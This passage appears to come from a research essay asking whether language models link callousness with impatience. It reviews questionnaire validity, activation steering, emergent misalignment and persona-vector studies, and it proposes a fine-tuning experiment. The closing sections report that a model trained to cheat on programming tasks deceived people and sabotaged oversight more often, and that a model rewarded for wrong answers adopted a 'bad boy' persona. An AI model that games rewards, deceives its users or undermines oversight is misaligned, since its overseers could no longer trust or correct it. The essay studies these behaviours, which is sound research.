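Even a model that answers consistently may be imitating people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reports an exchange in which a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and smaller or equal amounts sooner. Asked how it had decided, it replied that it had no use for money and had estimated how impatient people usually are. Models' accounts of their own reasoning can be wrong, but this model had clearly recognised the test. A model that imitated an impatient person would produce a high discount rate (k) without being impatient in its own tasks.

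Researchers can change these preferences directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activity, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, fine-tuned a model to have a chosen attitude to risk. Neither experiment tested whether the model's concern for others also changed.

### What questionnaires can show

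Most of the evidence on dark traits comes from human questionnaires, and researchers disagree about whether these are valid for language models. *MindShift* (2025) defends them, based on tests in which models prompted to have particular traits took the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long clinical questionnaire. Large models' scores moved in the expected direction at least 95 per cent of the time, and answers to related questions agreed about as well as they do in people. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) objects that models' scores are unstable and that human answers reflect psychological processes that models may not have.

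The *MindShift* results show that a model can answer as a person with a given trait would. They help show which traits the model has learned to associate, but not whether it will act on them. Berg and Lulla found that strengthening features labelled "narcissistic", "Machiavellian" and "threats" raised the model's Dark Triad score from 2.56 to 2.96 but did not measurably change its choices in the scenarios.

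Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, compared questionnaires with behaviour more broadly. They wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 tendencies, including fairness and several kinds of impulsivity and risk-taking. Models had to choose an action, advise a user or carry out a task. Their questionnaire scores differed from their behaviour by 22.7 percentage points on average. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was in acting rashly when upset, on which models often scored higher in the questionnaires than in their behaviour. A model that scores as impulsive on a questionnaire may therefore behave quite cautiously.

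Liu and colleagues also found that pushing a model towards one trait can bring in another, depending on the method. They made a model less organised by adjusting its internal activity, based on either the reasons for disorganised choices or the choices themselves. With the first method, the model's reason for leaving groceries in their bags was that it enjoyed being spontaneous. With the second, the reason was that it couldn't be bothered, and the adjustment matched an internal feature for phrases such as "I don't care". An experiment on the package could produce a false link between traits in the same way, although indifference to unpacking is not callousness.

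### The missing experiment

No published study appears to measure both callousness and the discounting of delayed rewards in the same model. Liu and colleagues came close, since they measured fairness, impulsivity and risk-taking together, and one of their models had been trained on bad medical advice. But none of their scenarios measured discounting, and unfairness is not the same as callousness.

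Lulla and colleagues gave 318 people gambling tasks, one of which also measured aversion to delay, but left them out when testing the models. They considered the tasks unsuitable for single questions and answers, and the results in humans had been weak. In the 277 people with complete data, none of the gambling measures helped to predict psychopathy once the analysis included empathy, age and sex.

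An experiment could test whether models learn from text to link callousness with impatience. Researchers would fine-tune some identical copies of one model on stories in which callous characters are hasty, fine-tune others on stories in which they are patient, and give a third group no stories. They would then train every copy to make callous choices whose consequences are all immediate, so that this training contained nothing about delay. If the copies trained on hasty characters became less patient than those trained on patient ones, the link must have come from the stories. The copies given no stories would show what association the model had already learned from ordinary text.

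To measure patience, researchers should give each copy tasks in which it can take a few points now or keep working for more, with the points counting towards a goal it is pursuing. They would first need to check that the order of the options doesn't affect its choices. They should also measure unrelated faults, such as careless spelling, in case the training merely produced a bad assistant.

### Whether later training would undo the link

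Developers train language models further after pretraining, partly by rewarding good answers, and this could weaken an acquired package. Wang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. They fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, this time using secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well.

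*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) suggests that later training leaves the learned characters in place and changes only how strongly they show. The study identified patterns of internal activity for particular traits early in pretraining, and the same patterns could still steer the finished model. Lulla and colleagues similarly suspect that safety training hides psychopathic traits without removing them, because the models scored lowest on psychopathy before fine-tuning and changed most on it afterwards. Wang and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since a few good examples might suppress a character as easily as a few bad ones bring it out.

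Researchers also disagree about when a suppressed character would return. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning changes a general disposition that carries across tasks. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning changes the model's estimate of what kind of author it is imitating, which can depend on the context. If the second account is right, a model might be considerate and patient in most conversations but callous and hasty when a prompt resembles training text featuring such characters.

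Rewards for completing long tasks would probably reduce haste more than callousness. A model that gave up early or took the first small gain would get less reward, but not caring about people wouldn't reduce its reward unless the reward depended on how it treated them. Training could therefore produce a patient but callous model. However, rewarding patience could also strengthen caring characters if the model still relied on imitation and had learned to associate patience with caring. In the table of characters, 5 per cent are callous overall, but only about 1.3 per cent of the patient ones are.

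Badly designed rewards could have the opposite effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, it became misaligned and sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning. Another model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks showed no misalignment on the main test, but it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often. Its "toxic persona" feature was also more active than before.
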